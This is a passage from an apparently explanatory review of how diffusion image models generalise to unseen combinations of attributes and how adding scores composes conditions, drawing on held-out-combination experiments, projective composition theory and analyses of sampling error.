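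So pure patch mixing is an incomplete explanation for these models, since distant regions matter when the category is decided. But a shared category is a much weaker assumption than a grammar. A mixture of two Gaussian clusters satisfies the assumption of Liu and colleagues, although it has no parts or rules. Even the longest descriptions left about three quarters of the gap remaining, which could come from lighting, layout or other details that the text omits.

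A test could instead examine what information from distant regions the network uses. An experimenter would add enough noise to a photograph of a rider on a horse to make the horse's head ambiguous, then replace the rider with either a different rider or something else, such as part of a sofa. Both replacements would differ from the original by the same amount in pixels. A patch model whose window includes the rider and a model that blends nearby training images both compare by pixel distance, so on average the two replacements should disturb their estimates of the head about equally. In a grammar the two riders are synonyms, so swapping them should disturb the estimate much less than inserting the sofa.

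The replacements would need to match in lighting and colour, and the photographs could not come from the training set. Repeating the test with attention restricted to local windows would show whether the difference depends on information from the distant region. If both replacements had the same effect on the network's output at every noise level, patch mixing or smoothing would be a real rival to the grammar. If the output changed little with a different rider but more with the sofa, and the network still relied on small windows for fine texture, patches would be the lowest level of a larger structure.

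## Experiments with held-out combinations of attributes

Researchers test whether a network has learned a general rule, such as "any colour can go with any shape", by training it from scratch on synthetic images that leave out some combinations of attributes and then asking it to generate those combinations.

### The design

The experimenter arranges the combinations of attributes in a grid, with a row for each shape and a column for each colour, then removes some cells from the training set but keeps at least one in every row and column. Every training image comes with its attribute values as conditioning. After training, the experimenter generates many samples for each removed combination and counts a sample as correct only if all its attributes are right.

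Because the images are simple, a program can score them. Some studies train classifiers to recognise each attribute, and others measure the object directly, for example by computing a circle's radius from its area. The combinations included in training serve as a control, because a model that can't draw six objects of any colour will fail to draw six blue ones whether or not it can combine attributes.

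### Why success can appear suddenly

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) used images of objects that varied in shape (circle or triangle), color (red or blue) and size (large or small). Their 5,000 training images covered four of the eight combinations: the large red circle and the three that differ from it in one attribute. The small blue triangle was the held-out combination furthest from the training set, because it differs from every training combination in at least two attributes.

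The model, a U-Net, learned the training combinations first, then the three nearer held-out ones, and the small blue triangle last. Shapes and sizes were roughly right after four passes through the data, but the objects were mostly red until about the tenth pass. Blue appeared after about 20 passes in the nearer held-out combinations and after about 40 in the small blue triangle, where accuracy rose abruptly.

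Okawa and colleagues attribute the abruptness to multiplication. They scored each combination by multiplying the probabilities that three classifiers gave to the requested shape, colour and size. If all three are 0.5, the product is 0.125, which is what guessing would give. If all three are 0.9, it is 0.73. Steady progress on each attribute can therefore look like a late jump in the product.

They illustrate this with a toy model in which a network has a probability p of learning each attribute at each time step, independently of the others, and never forgets one. The probability that it has learned all n attributes by step t is

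(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

If the network has probability p = 0.05 of learning a given attribute at each step, the chance that it has learned that attribute is 51% by step 14 and 90% by step 45. The chance that it has learned all three of a set of three attributes is 13% by step 14 and 73% by step 45. The chance reaches one half after 14 steps for one attribute, 31 for three and 53 for ten. This waiting time grows logarithmically with the number of attributes, while the number of combinations doubles with each additional two-valued attribute. A network that keeps learning attributes would therefore gain new combinations at an accelerating rate.

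Multiplication explains only part of the result. Colour lagged behind the other factors, so the product rose when colour did. The U-Net could also draw some held-out blue objects about 20 passes before it could draw a small blue triangle, so its rule for colour did not at first apply to every shape and size. The toy model leaves this out because it treats "make it blue" as a single skill that works everywhere once learned.

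Okawa and colleagues found a similar order, with one exception, in photographs of faces from CelebA that varied in gender, smile and hair colour. They attribute the exception to the larger number of women in the dataset. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2025) also describes models as generalising step by step, in an order that follows the structure of the data.

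A network that scores low on a held-out combination may still be able to produce it. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, tracked how the attributes of generated images changed over training and found points where the direction of change shifted suddenly. From these points on, they could make the model produce the requested attribute by intervening on its internal representation, although ordinary prompts still failed. Measuring accuracy with prompts alone can therefore make a capability seem to emerge later than it did.

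### Training sets that hide the rule

Even if a model has seen every attribute value, it can fail to generate new combinations when two values always occur together in training. In another experiment, Okawa and colleagues trained a model on four combinations in which the only small object was a blue triangle. When asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles, because it had learned to associate the label "small" with the triangle as well as the size.

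The successful training set also contained only one combination with a small object, a small red circle, but it included a large red circle too. These two differ only in size, so comparing them shows what "small" means, whereas the failing set had no two combinations that differed only in size.

Okawa and colleagues continued training the failed model on images of a missing combination, but this did not correct the mistake. When they added large blue triangles, the model still drew small triangles in place of small circles. When they added small circles, it lost the ability to draw colours and shapes that it could draw before.

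### Separate codes for separate attributes

A network could store an object's horizontal position x and vertical position y as one combined code or as two separate ones. With N possible values for each, learning a combined code would take about N² examples, while learning separate codes might take only about 2N. In *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for these codes in U-Nets trained to draw a blurred spot at a requested position.

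In one experiment, opposite edges of the image were joined, so that x and y each ran in a circle. Two separate circular codes form a surface that needs four dimensions, whereas a combined code could form an ordinary doughnut in three. The network's internal activity was closer to the surface in four dimensions, with x and y varying in nearly perpendicular directions.

But different values of x also had nearly perpendicular codes, almost as if 15 and 16 were unrelated labels. This predicts that the network can combine any x and y values that appeared in training but can't fill in an x value that didn't. To test this, Liang and colleagues used images of a vertical and a horizontal stripe and left out every image in which either stripe lay between pixels 13 and 19. When they asked for a vertical stripe inside this gap and a horizontal one outside it, the model placed only the horizontal stripe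 correctly.

When the training set also included images of single stripes at every position, the model could cross two stripes at positions where it had never seen a crossing. A model trained only on single stripes drew just one when asked for two. So a network has to learn both the parts and the rule for combining them from examples.

A diffusion model may not need many of these examples. When Liang and colleagues trained on spots alone, the number of images needed to reach 60% accuracy grew with the square of the image width. When they added single stripes, it grew in proportion to the width.

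### More combinations or more images

A larger training set usually contains both more combinations of attributes and more images of each combination. Sethi and colleagues varied the two separately in their framework, the Visual Generative Lab, using a 22-million-parameter transformer that works directly on pixels. Each image in this experiment showed one centred shape. They trained on 8, 16 or 24 of the 32 possible combinations of four shapes and eight colours, with 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images in total. For a given total, training on more combinations improved accuracy on the held-out ones, even though there were fewer images of each. Adding images without adding combinations gave no consistent improvement.

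They then changed the numbers of shapes and colours, always with about 15,000 images:

| Shapes × colours | Combinations in training | Combinations per shape | Combinations per colour | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 38% |
| 8 × 8 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 42% |
| 4 × 16 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 59% |
| 4 × 8 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 90% |
| 8 × 8 | 32 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 8 × 16 | 32 | 4 | 2 | 100% |
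| Six larger training sets | 24 to 96 | 6 to 12 | 2 to 6 | 100% |

Accuracy was near 40% when each shape appeared in two combinations on average, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% in every case with six or more. Some of the perfect scores, including the one for the 8 × 16 grid with 32 combinations, come from a single trained model.

The number of combinations per colour helps to explain the low scores. If eight training combinations include all eight colours, each colour has exactly one shape. No two training images then differ only in shape, which is the same flaw in the data that led to the U-Net's errors with small objects. The 4 × 16 grid with 16 combinations has this problem too. But having one shape per colour can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy was also low on the 8 × 8 grid with 16 combinations, where colours had two shapes on average.

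A separate experiment on the 4 × 8 grid used 11 training combinations instead of eight, so at least one colour appeared with more than one shape. The models drew the requested shape 93% of the time and the requested colour 94% of the time, after training on only about 3,400 images.

The outcome should depend on chance when the training set leaves the rule ambiguous, and it did with eight combinations, where the standard deviation of accuracy across three training runs was 38 percentage points, as large as the average accuracy. Sethi and colleagues also drew five random sets of 16 training combinations from the same grid. Four sets gave 100% accuracy and the fifth gave 87.5%, so the choice of combinations mattered little.

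The successes are hard to explain by smoothing alone, because blending training images doesn't produce a held-out pair of colour and shape. The networks must have learned something about colour that applies to more than one shape.

### Some attributes combine more easily than others

Sethi and colleagues also trained models on eight pairs of attributes at three levels of coverage. The table gives the accuracy of one attribute from each pair on held-out combinations:

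| Pair | Attribute scored | 25% coverage | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and position | Colour | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Colour and shape | Shape | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Position and size | Size | 46% | 96% | 100% |
| Colour and count | Count | 38% | 38% | 97% |
| Position and shape | Shape | 13% | 55% | 100% |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 6% | 74% | 100% |
| Size and shape | Size | 26% | 51% | 72% |
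| Shape and count | Shape | 13% | 14% | 10% |

The models drew the training combinations almost perfectly for every pair, so the low figures reflect failures to combine attributes in new ways. Colour needs the fewest training combinations, perhaps because changing an object's colour doesn't change its outline. Size and shape are harder to separate, since a circle and a triangle with the same value for "size" cover different areas. At 75% coverage, most of the size errors were triangles that had the right shape but were slightly too large.

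Shape with count was the only pair for which greater coverage improved neither attribute's accuracy. At 75% coverage, 10% of samples had the right shapes and 46% the right number of objects. In 79% of samples, neighbouring objects merged into a single blob that matched no shape. The objects stood in a row only a few pixels apart, so a small error in their outlines could join them. Four shapes and three counts make 12 combinations, so 75% coverage left only about three to test. The model failed on these unseen combinations, but the failure may have more to do with drawing narrow gaps than with pairing shapes and numbers.

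Values outside the training range were harder for the models than new combinations. In models trained on one attribute at a time, accuracy outside the range was 51.5% for size, 29.7% for position and 52.5% for count. The models drew circles reliably up to about four pixels above the largest training radius of 20 pixels. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference to any attribute. Accuracy for rotation averaged 68%, but it varied widely among ten models that differed only in their random starting weights. Four extrapolated almost perfectly, and three failed badly near the angle furthest from the training range.

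An out-of-range value for one attribute can also make the model get in-range attributes wrong. Sethi and colleagues trained a model on size, position, shape and colour, and it drew held-out combinations perfectly. When they requested a position outside the training range, accuracy fell to 32% for shape and 80% for size, while colour stayed at 100%. An out-of-range size left the other three attributes at 100%. The model therefore learned rules separate enough to combine familiar values, but its rule for shape still depends on position.

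### Scenes with several objects

Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, built larger grids from rendered three-dimensional scenes, using a framework called MOSAIC. Each of its three tasks combines two attributes with ten values each:

- *Attribution:* the colour of a sphere and the colour of a cube in the same scene.
- *Counting:* the number of spheres, from one to ten, and their shared colour.
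- *Spatial relations:* the direction from a brown sphere to a second sphere, and the colour of the second sphere.

They removed whole diagonals from the ten-by-ten grid, wrapping around at the edges. A diagonal contains every row and every column exactly once, so all values lose the same number of combinations. The total number of images stayed almost constant, which means that removing combinations left more images for each of the others:

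| Diagonals removed | Coverage | Combinations per value | Images per combination (10,000 in total) | Images per combination (100,000 in total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9 | 111 | 1,111 |
| 3 | 70% | 7 | 143 | 1,429 |
| 5 | 50% | 5 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 8 | 20% | 2 | 500 | 5,000 |

Accuracy on held-out combinations fell in all three tasks as more diagonals were removed. It fell least for attribution and most for spatial relations, although models drew the training combinations of both tasks reliably. Most of the experiments used a transformer with about 90 million parameters. A U-Net of similar size showed the same trend, with accuracy dropping sharply once more than half of the combinations were missing. Accuracy levelled off during training, so longer training would not have helped.

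The errors differed between tasks. In attribution, models confused similar colours, such as purple with red or blue. When they miscounted, they were usually off by one. The errors in direction had no clear pattern, and Jeong and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned direction as something separate from colour.

The choice of diagonals may have contributed to the difference between tasks. Jeong and colleagues removed adjacent diagonals, so each colour lost a run of neighbouring directions. With five diagonals removed, red spheres appear in only half of the circle around the brown sphere during training, and the model is tested on the other half. In the counting task, the missing counts for red are one and seven to ten, so the model has seen between two and six red spheres and must draw as many as ten. In attribution, neighbouring rows are unrelated colours, so adjacency makes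 no difference. Sethi and colleagues removed cells at random, which usually leaves similar values in the same row. Removing random cells from the MOSAIC grid, with the same number removed from each row and column, would show how much of the difference between tasks comes from the layout of the gaps.

The same decline appeared in more varied scenes with pairs of objects, such as a bicycle and a couch. Models often drew only one of the two objects when the prompt asked for a pair that had never occurred together in training. One of the removed diagonals contained all the pairs of identical objects, such as two laptops, so some prompts required the model to draw two of the same object for the first time.

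### When counting is neither memorised nor learned

Jeong and colleagues also trained models on single attributes, with nothing held out, to separate learning a value from combining it with others. Accuracy for colours and directions was over 90% at every training-set size from 2,000 to 100,000 images. Counting was nearly perfect with 2,000 images, failed with 10,000 and 50,000, and recovered with 100,000.

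With 2,000 training images, the models succeeded by copying, since nearly all their samples met the usual criterion for a memorised image. With 10,000 and 50,000, there were too many scenes to memorise but too few to learn to count. Accuracy peaked early in training and then fell, while the training loss kept decreasing. With 10,000 images, even the best version of the U-Net generated the right number of objects in all scenes with one object but only 44% of scenes with ten. As training continued, it generated too few objects increasingly often, although the images stayed sharp.

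In the Random Hierarchy Model, networks with enough data learned the rules before they began to copy. In counting tasks, a network can also lose part of a rule it has begun to learn, even without widespread copying. Early stopping would limit the problem here too, but only if the experimenter tracks the number of objects, because the problem can't be detected from the training loss or image sharpness.

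Scene complexity accounted for much of the difficulty. When Jeong and colleagues added objects to the colour and direction tasks, accuracy with 10,000 images fell there too, though less than for counting. Confining each object to its own sector of the image greatly improved counting. In a version with cars and textured backgrounds, it raised counting accuracy from 70% to 99% with 10,000 images. Making some counts rarer than others had much less effect. On held-out combinations, however, fixed sectors improved counting and direction only modestly, and colour accuracy fell.

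### Does more data help?

The two studies seem to disagree about whether more training images improve accuracy on held-out combinations. Jeong and colleagues found that accuracy improved in all three tasks as the training set grew from 10,000 to 100,000 images, but Sethi and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding images of the same combinations.

Both groups held the total number of images roughly constant while varying how many combinations the model saw, and both found lower accuracy with fewer combinations. In MOSAIC, removing eight diagonals instead of one gave each remaining combination four and a half times as many images, but this did not make up for the lost combinations. The two groups' results disagree only on what happens when the combinations stay the same and the number of images grows.

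Several differences in design could explain this, but the most important is probably how much images of the same combination vary. In the colour-and-shape experiment, every blue square has the same size and position, and the images differ only in noise and slight changes in colour. After a few hundred such images, another one adds almost no information. In MOSAIC, the objects' positions vary, so each new image of a red sphere and a blue cube shows a different arrangement. The model can then learn from more images which features belong to the combination and which are free to vary.

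The studies also used different amounts of data: Sethi and colleagues compared training sets with 208 to 1,875 images per combination, whereas the smallest MOSAIC sets had as few as 111. Some of the improvement in MOSAIC could come from a range that Sethi and colleagues did not test. In counting, models still drew many of the training combinations wrongly at 10,000 images. More data helped them draw single values better, which raises accuracy on held-out combinations even if the models have not learned a better rule for combining values. This can't explain the improvement in attribution, where models already drew the training combinations reliably.

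Jeong and colleagues also used a larger network than Sethi and colleagues, and it works on compressed images instead of pixels. Sethi and colleagues found that compression greatly reduced extrapolation in their setting, partly because it left the transformer with fewer image pieces to process, but they did not test its effect on held-out combinations. The labels for colour and shape probably do not explain the difference in results, since both groups gave their models these values as unrelated categories.

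Repeating the colour-and-shape experiment with objects at random positions would test the main explanation. If more images of the same combinations then improved held-out accuracy, the two studies would be consistent.

### What the model is told, and what it predicts

The form of the conditioning can change how well a model generalises on the same grid of attributes. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion transformers on the three attributes that Okawa and colleagues had used. When the model received exact values, such as the precise hue, it learned all the held-out combinations. When it received only a two-way label, such as "red" or "blue", it generalised only partly, and some of its samples were wrong. When they left each attribute out of the conditioning 10% of the time during training, the model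 usually failed on several held-out combinations, even though it was given every attribute at generation. Using two-way labels and also leaving out attributes gave the worst results.

Jeong and colleagues argue that exact colour values in effect show the model a dense set of combinations, which ordinary labels do not. This may explain why the early experiments looked more encouraging than MOSAIC. The numerical order of the values also matters. When Sethi and colleagues replaced the number for a circle's radius with a CLIP-encoded sentence stating it, accuracy on radii between the training values fell from 97% to 13%.

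How well a model combines attributes also depends on what it predicts. Farid and colleagues compared a diffusion transformer with MaskGIT, an image model that divides a picture into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and learns to fill in masked ones. MaskGIT did much worse on held-out combinations. To find out why, they tested models that differ from it in one respect at a time. The largest improvement came from predicting continuous values instead of choosing among tokens. A model trained with a diffusion loss to fill in masked pieces combined attributes well, so masking was not the cause.

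Masked text diffusion models also choose among tokens, so they might share this weakness. But the comparison may not hold, because words are natural units of text and MaskGIT's tokens are an artificial code for image patches. Farid and colleagues partly fixed MaskGIT by adding a second task, predicting the network's own internal representation of the masked regions. Data2vec trains on a similar task, and it learned the Random Hierarchy Model from far fewer samples than ordinary token prediction did.

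### How many combinations a model must see

If colour and shape act independently, a learner that assumes this could work out every combination after seeing every colour in one shape and every shape in one colour. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 19 of the 100 combinations. The successful training set of Okawa and colleagues follows the same pattern, with a large red circle and versions of it that each differ in size, colour or shape alone.

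Trained networks usually need more combinations than the minimum required in principle to separate the attributes. The 20 combinations in the hardest MOSAIC grids meet that minimum, because they link every value to every other through a chain of shared rows and columns, but accuracy on the other 80 combinations was poor. Both studies suggest that two combinations per value are too few. Six combinations per shape were enough for single coloured shapes, and the U-Nets trained on MOSAIC performed much worse when each value appeared in fewer than five. Harder pairs, such as size with shape, need more, and nobody has found a sufficient number for shape with count.

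For the compositional explanation, it matters whether this requirement is a fixed number of combinations per value or a fixed fraction of the grid. With 100 shapes and 100 colours, six combinations per shape would be 600 out of 10,000, while half the grid would be 5,000. The gap widens with every attribute. Three attributes with 100 values each have a million combinations. If six per value were enough, a model would need only 600 well-chosen combinations, whereas a model that needed half the grid would need 500,000 and would avoid very little of the curse of dimensionality.

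The results of Sethi and colleagues favour the explanation that accuracy depends on the number of training combinations per attribute value, rather than on the fraction of all combinations in the training set. At the same coverage of 25%, accuracy was 38% on the smallest grid, 42% and 59% on the two intermediate ones, and 100% on the largest, which had eight shapes and 16 colours, so a fixed fraction can't explain the differences. Across all 12 training sets, the number of combinations per shape predicted accuracy better than coverage did, but hardly better than the total number of combinations. The 100% accuracy on the largest grid comes from only one trained model. In MOSAIC every grid has the same size, so five combinations per value is always half the grid, and its results can't separate the two explanations.

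A grid of 40 shapes and 40 colours would test whether models learn a rule for each attribute, because six combinations per shape would cover only 15% of the grid. If models still drew nearly all the held-out combinations correctly, the number of combinations they need would grow with the number of values, as expected if they had learned such rules. If accuracy collapsed, their success on small grids would be due more to having seen most of the neighbouring cells.

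## When scores can be combined: conditions for success and failure

In the held-out attribute experiments, a single network received a new combination of conditions and had to generate an image that matched it. A sampler can also build the combination by computing a score for each familiar condition and adding the scores. The mathematics of this addition shows when a new combination should succeed, and it also applies to single networks.

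### Adding scores

Let p₁ be the density of photographs of a particular dog and p₂ the density of oil paintings. Their product is large only for images that are likely under both. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the scores add:

∇ log(p₁(x) · p₂(x)) = ∇ log p₁(x) + ∇ log p₂(x)

Turning the product into a proper density only adds a constant to its logarithm, which disappears in the gradient.

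Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, used this to combine prompts. Text-to-image models at the time often gave one object's colour to another, perhaps because they squeezed the whole caption into a list of numbers of fixed length. Liu and colleagues split the caption into conditions c₁, …, cₙ and computed a separate score for each. If the conditions are independent given the image, Bayes' rule gives

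p(x | c₁, …, cₙ) ∝ p(x) · [p(x | c₁)/p(x)] · … · [p(x | cₙ)/p(x)]

where p(x) is the distribution without conditions. Writing s for the score, the sampler uses

s(x) + Σ wᵢ · (s(x | cᵢ) − s(x))

The weights wᵢ set how strongly each condition counts. With one condition, the weighted combination is classifier-free guidance, a common way to make a diffusion model follow its prompt more closely. Dividing by a condition's density instead of multiplying by it gives a "not" operator. This operator needs a second, positive condition, because random noise satisfies "not dark" as well as a bright photograph does.

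One of their tests used CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes of simple solid objects. The training images contained one to five objects, but each label gave the position of only one. When the researchers asked for objects at three positions, adding the scores was 24% more accurate than the best alternative.

### What to divide by

Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* that the derivation from Bayes' rule can't explain how a sampler produces images outside the training distribution. Suppose every image under p₁ has a single object on the left and every image under p₂ has a single object on the right. An image with two objects has zero density under both, and therefore under their product. Bayes' rule doesn't help, because no image in the training distribution satisfies both conditions.

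Their solution is to divide by the density of empty backgrounds, p_b, instead of the unconditional density. A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose an image has two regions, each empty or full, and noise gives each region a 1% chance of being in the wrong state. Under p₁ the left region should be full and the right one empty, under p₂ the reverse, and under p_b both should be empty. The unconditional distribution p_u is an equal mixture of p₁ and p₂. After rescaling to add up to 100%, the combinations give:

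| Image | p₁p₂ | p₁p₂ / p_u | p₁p₂ / p_b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 25% | 49% | 98% |
| One object | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| No objects | 25% | 49% | 0.01% |

Where either p₁ or p₂ has an object, the other gives a higher probability to an empty region. Dividing by p_b cancels this bias, but dividing by p_u doesn't, and with three regions and three requested objects it would give an empty image 99% of the time.

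Bradley and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on CLEVR. They trained models on images with one object each, then combined the scores for up to nine object positions. With an empty background, the sampler could produce several objects before quality declined. When they used the unconditional distribution instead, the combination failed completely, and requests for many objects often produced none.

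In a third experiment, each condition fixed one object's position and added up to four others at random, while the background images had one to five objects at random positions. The sampler could then generate images with more than five objects, with some artefacts. Liu and colleagues used similar training data. In such crowded scenes, the rest of the image depends little on any one object's position, so the unconditional distribution can serve as an approximate background.

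### Factorised conditionals

The property that makes the addition work is called *factorised conditionals*. The pixels fall into separate groups M₀, M₁, …, M_k, which are independent of one another. Condition i changes the distribution of the pixels in Mᵢ and leaves all the others as they are in the background. In the ratio of the two densities, everything outside Mᵢ then cancels:

pᵢ(x) / p_b(x) = pᵢ(pixels in Mᵢ) / p_b(pixels in Mᵢ)

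Suppose one condition puts a sphere in the lower left of a scene and another puts a cube in the upper right. The sphere's ratio depends only on pixels in the lower left, so its contribution to the score is zero everywhere else. Likewise, the cube's contribution is zero outside the upper right. The sampler in effect pastes each object onto the background without disturbing the other. Diffusion noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so the groups of pixels remain independent at every noise level. The sum is therefore the exact score of the noisy combination, and an ordinary sampler generates the right images.

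Bradley and colleagues define the goal more generally as *projective composition*. For each distribution pᵢ, the user chooses a feature to preserve, such as the pixels in one region or the style of a painting. A projective composition is any distribution that matches each pᵢ in its chosen feature. It can include images that are impossible under every pᵢ. For some choices of features, no such distribution exists, and the definition doesn't include a method for constructing one when it does.

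The groups can also be divided by colour channel instead of by location. In CLEVR, a yellow object has roughly the same red and green values as the grey background and differs mainly in the blue channel. The theory predicts that yellow combines easily with colours whose blue values are close to the background's. In the experiment, yellow objects combined successfully with blue, cyan and magenta objects, but not with brown, grey, green or red.

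### One network with several conditions

At the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Bradley extended this theory to a single network that receives several conditions at once. In a *conditional projective composition*, the distribution for any set of conditions is a product of independent pieces, one for each active condition and one for the remaining pixels. At each pixel, a *local conditional score* depends on only a few pixels and a few of the conditions. Earlier work on locality in unconditional models covered only the dependence on pixels.

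Bradley proved that the two properties are equivalent when they use the same groups of pixels. If the density is a product, its logarithm is a sum with one term per group. Differentiating with respect to a pixel leaves only the term for that pixel's group, which contains only that group's pixels and condition. For the converse, suppose the score at pixel i doesn't depend on pixel k in another group. Then

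∂² log p / ∂xᵢ ∂xₖ = 0

If this holds for every such pair, log p must be a sum of separate functions, one per group, so the density is a product.

Real scenes satisfy the condition only approximately, since objects cast shadows and hide one another. Bradley also proved that an approximate composition has an approximately local conditional score, and that the approximation improves as noise is added. A network could therefore determine the number and positions of the objects early in sampling, and the shadows and overlaps later.

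To test the theory, Bradley trained networks on CLEVR scenes with one to three objects and requested more. The table gives the largest number that each network could reach, by a lenient standard that mainly requires success in half the samples:

| How the positions were given in training | Standard network | Network forced to be local |
|---|---|---|
| Grid marking every object | 7 | not tested |
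| Grid marking one object, chosen at random | 2 | 9 |
| List of all the positions | 3 | 9 |

The two grid networks trained on the same images. No training request marked more than one object, so the rules "draw an object at every mark" and "draw an object at one of the marks" fit the training data equally well. The rules differ only when a request contains several marks.

Bradley then removed one mark at a time from a request for four objects and measured how the output changed at each location. In the network that could generate up to seven objects, each location responded at high noise almost only to its own mark. In the network trained with single marks, locations either ignored the marks or responded to distant ones. Both networks relied on nearby pixels at high noise, so pixel locality alone does not explain why only one succeeded.

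Bradley replaced the failing network with one that denoises overlapping patches. Each patch covered 5 × 5 cells of a 16 × 16 grid, and the network received only the patch's position and the marks inside it. The training images and labels stayed the same, but the limit rose from two objects to nine. When Bradley enlarged the patches to cover the whole image, the failure returned.

The figure of nine may be too high, because the training scenes contained unmarked objects and the automatic count includes any extra objects the network draws. Training on scenes with a single object avoids this problem. Under that condition, the standard network drew only one object however many were requested, while the local network could draw up to five, although some merged.

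The intervention shows that enforcing local conditional scores can make a network generalise to more objects. The equivalence implies that any network that places objects exactly independently must have such scores. There is still no explanation of when ordinary training produces them, but the labels made a large difference in these experiments.

### Conditions that affect the whole image

A condition such as "watercolour" affects every pixel, so it can't have a region of its own. The theory still applies if some reversible transformation turns the pixels into features that separate the conditions. For example, some features might describe style and others content. But sampling is then harder, because noise that is independent across pixels is usually not independent across features. A network would need to learn a different transformation for each noise level. Rotations are an exception,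 since they leave Gaussian noise unchanged.

Bradley looked for both kinds of structure in SDXL, a large text-to-image model. One prompt placed a dog to the left of a horse and a cat to the right of it. Each pixel's estimate depended mainly on nearby pixels, especially at low noise. But removing a word had nearly the same effect in different parts of the image, so "dog" did not mainly affect the left side. SDXL also rarely put all three animals in the right places.

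To test whether concepts use separate features, Bradley measured how 24 prompts covering animals, art styles, foods and accessories changed the network's internal activity compared with an empty prompt. If animals and styles used separate features, their changes should be perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of zero. The similarity was 0.27 to 0.33 between categories and 0.41 to 0.47 within them.

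This is weak evidence for separate features. The similarity between categories is well above zero, and prompts about related things would probably have similar effects even in a network that can't combine them with anything else. The ratio of within-category to between-category similarity was 1.4 to 1.6 inside the network, compared with 1.42 for the pixels of the finished images. The theory requires perpendicular changes, but even those would not be sufficient. Bradley describes the SDXL results as only suggestive.

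SDXL's training data are also secret, so Bradley repeated the test on a model trained on 50 million Flickr images with known captions. The ratios were similar, at 1.49 to 1.68. A search of the captions found a cat eating sushi, in a mural on a restaurant wall, but no cow jumping over a candlestick. The model could still generate some plausible images of the cow scene.

### Errors in sampling

Soiffer and colleagues distinguish two reasons adding scores can fail. The sampler may generate the wrong distribution even when every score is exact, or the network's scores may be wrong.

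The first kind of error appears in an example with two Gaussian distributions that have mean zero and variances 0.1 and 10. The task is to combine them with a weight of one half each, so that the target density is proportional to √(p₁p₂). The score of a Gaussian with variance v is −x/v, so the inverse variances average:

1/v = ½ · (1/0.1) + ½ · (1/10) = 5.05, and therefore v ≈ 0.198

During sampling, however, the scores are those of noisy data, and noise of variance σ² increases each variance by σ². The sampler should pull x towards zero with strength 1/(0.198 + σ²), but averaging the two noisy scores gives

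½ · 1/(0.1 + σ²) + ½ · 1/(10 + σ²)

| Noise level σ | Correct strength | Strength from averaging | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0100 | 0.0095 | 96% |
| 3 | 0.109 | 0.081 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 3.47 | 2.68 | 77% |
| 0 | 5.05 | 5.05 | 100% |

The averaged score is correct at the end of sampling, but its pull on the samples is too weak for most of the process before that. With one source, a deterministic sampler shrinks the variance of its samples from v + σ² to v. Averaging two scores averages the logarithms of these shrinkage factors, so with variances of 0.1 and 10 the final variance is their geometric mean, √(0.1 × 10) = 1. That is five times the correct value, and the ratio grows without limit as the two variances move further apart.

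Feynman–Kac correction can reduce this error. It generates a group of samples together, gives each a weight that compensates for the error, then copies samples with high weights and drops those with low ones. Soiffer and colleagues proved that factorised conditionals need no correction, because all the weights stay equal.

### Errors in the learned score

A second Gaussian example, in two dimensions, shows the other kind of error. The base distribution has variance 1 in both directions. One condition raises the horizontal variance to 10, and the other raises the vertical variance to 10. These conditionals are factorised, and combining them gives variance 10 in both directions.

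About 12% of samples from this combination have both coordinates more than 3 away from zero. The share is 0.09% under either condition alone and 0.0007% under the base distribution. A network trained on samples from these three distributions therefore learns almost nothing about the scores in that region, although the sampler needs all three there.

Subtracting the base score makes errors in the scores matter more. At the point (5, 5), the exact scores are (−0.5, −5) and (−5, −0.5) for the two conditions and (−5, −5) for the base. Adding the first two and subtracting the third leaves (−0.5, −0.5). This is a small difference between large numbers, so a 10% error in the base score is as large as the correct answer.

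Soiffer and colleagues compared exact scores with those of a network trained on 10,000 samples, with and without a correction that used groups of 256. They varied the base distribution to control whether the conditionals were factorised and whether the target lay in a region that the training data covered. The table gives the distance between the generated samples and the target. On this measure, the distance between two round Gaussian clouds with the same centre is the difference between their standard deviations.

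| Conditionals | Target covered by training data | Exact scores | Exact, corrected | Learned scores | Learned, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised | Yes | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Not factorised | Yes | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Factorised | No | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 2.82 |
| Not factorised | No | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 2.83 |

In the third row, learning the scores more than triples the distance, even though simple addition is the right method for that case. The correction then makes the result far worse. Its weights should all be equal here, so any differences come from the network's errors, and the method keeps copying samples whose weights those errors inflate. The final distance of 2.82 is larger than the 2.16 obtained by ignoring both conditions and sampling from the base distribution.

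In the last row, sampling error is the larger problem, since most of the distance is present without correction even when the scores are exact. But score error matters too, because the correction that would remove the sampling error works only with accurate scores. In a test with mixtures of Gaussians, a moderate correction improved the results even outside the training region, and the results got worse again only with larger groups of samples.

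The researchers also trained a U-Net on generated photographs of rooms that were empty or contained a couch, a second object (a painting or a coffee table), or both. Couches and paintings are nearly factorised because paintings hang on the wall, but couches and coffee tables both take up floor space. When rooms with both objects were common in the training data, correction helped the sampler produce both. When such rooms were rare, the sampler often produced a couch or a painting without the other, it never produced a couch and a table together, and many images were warped.

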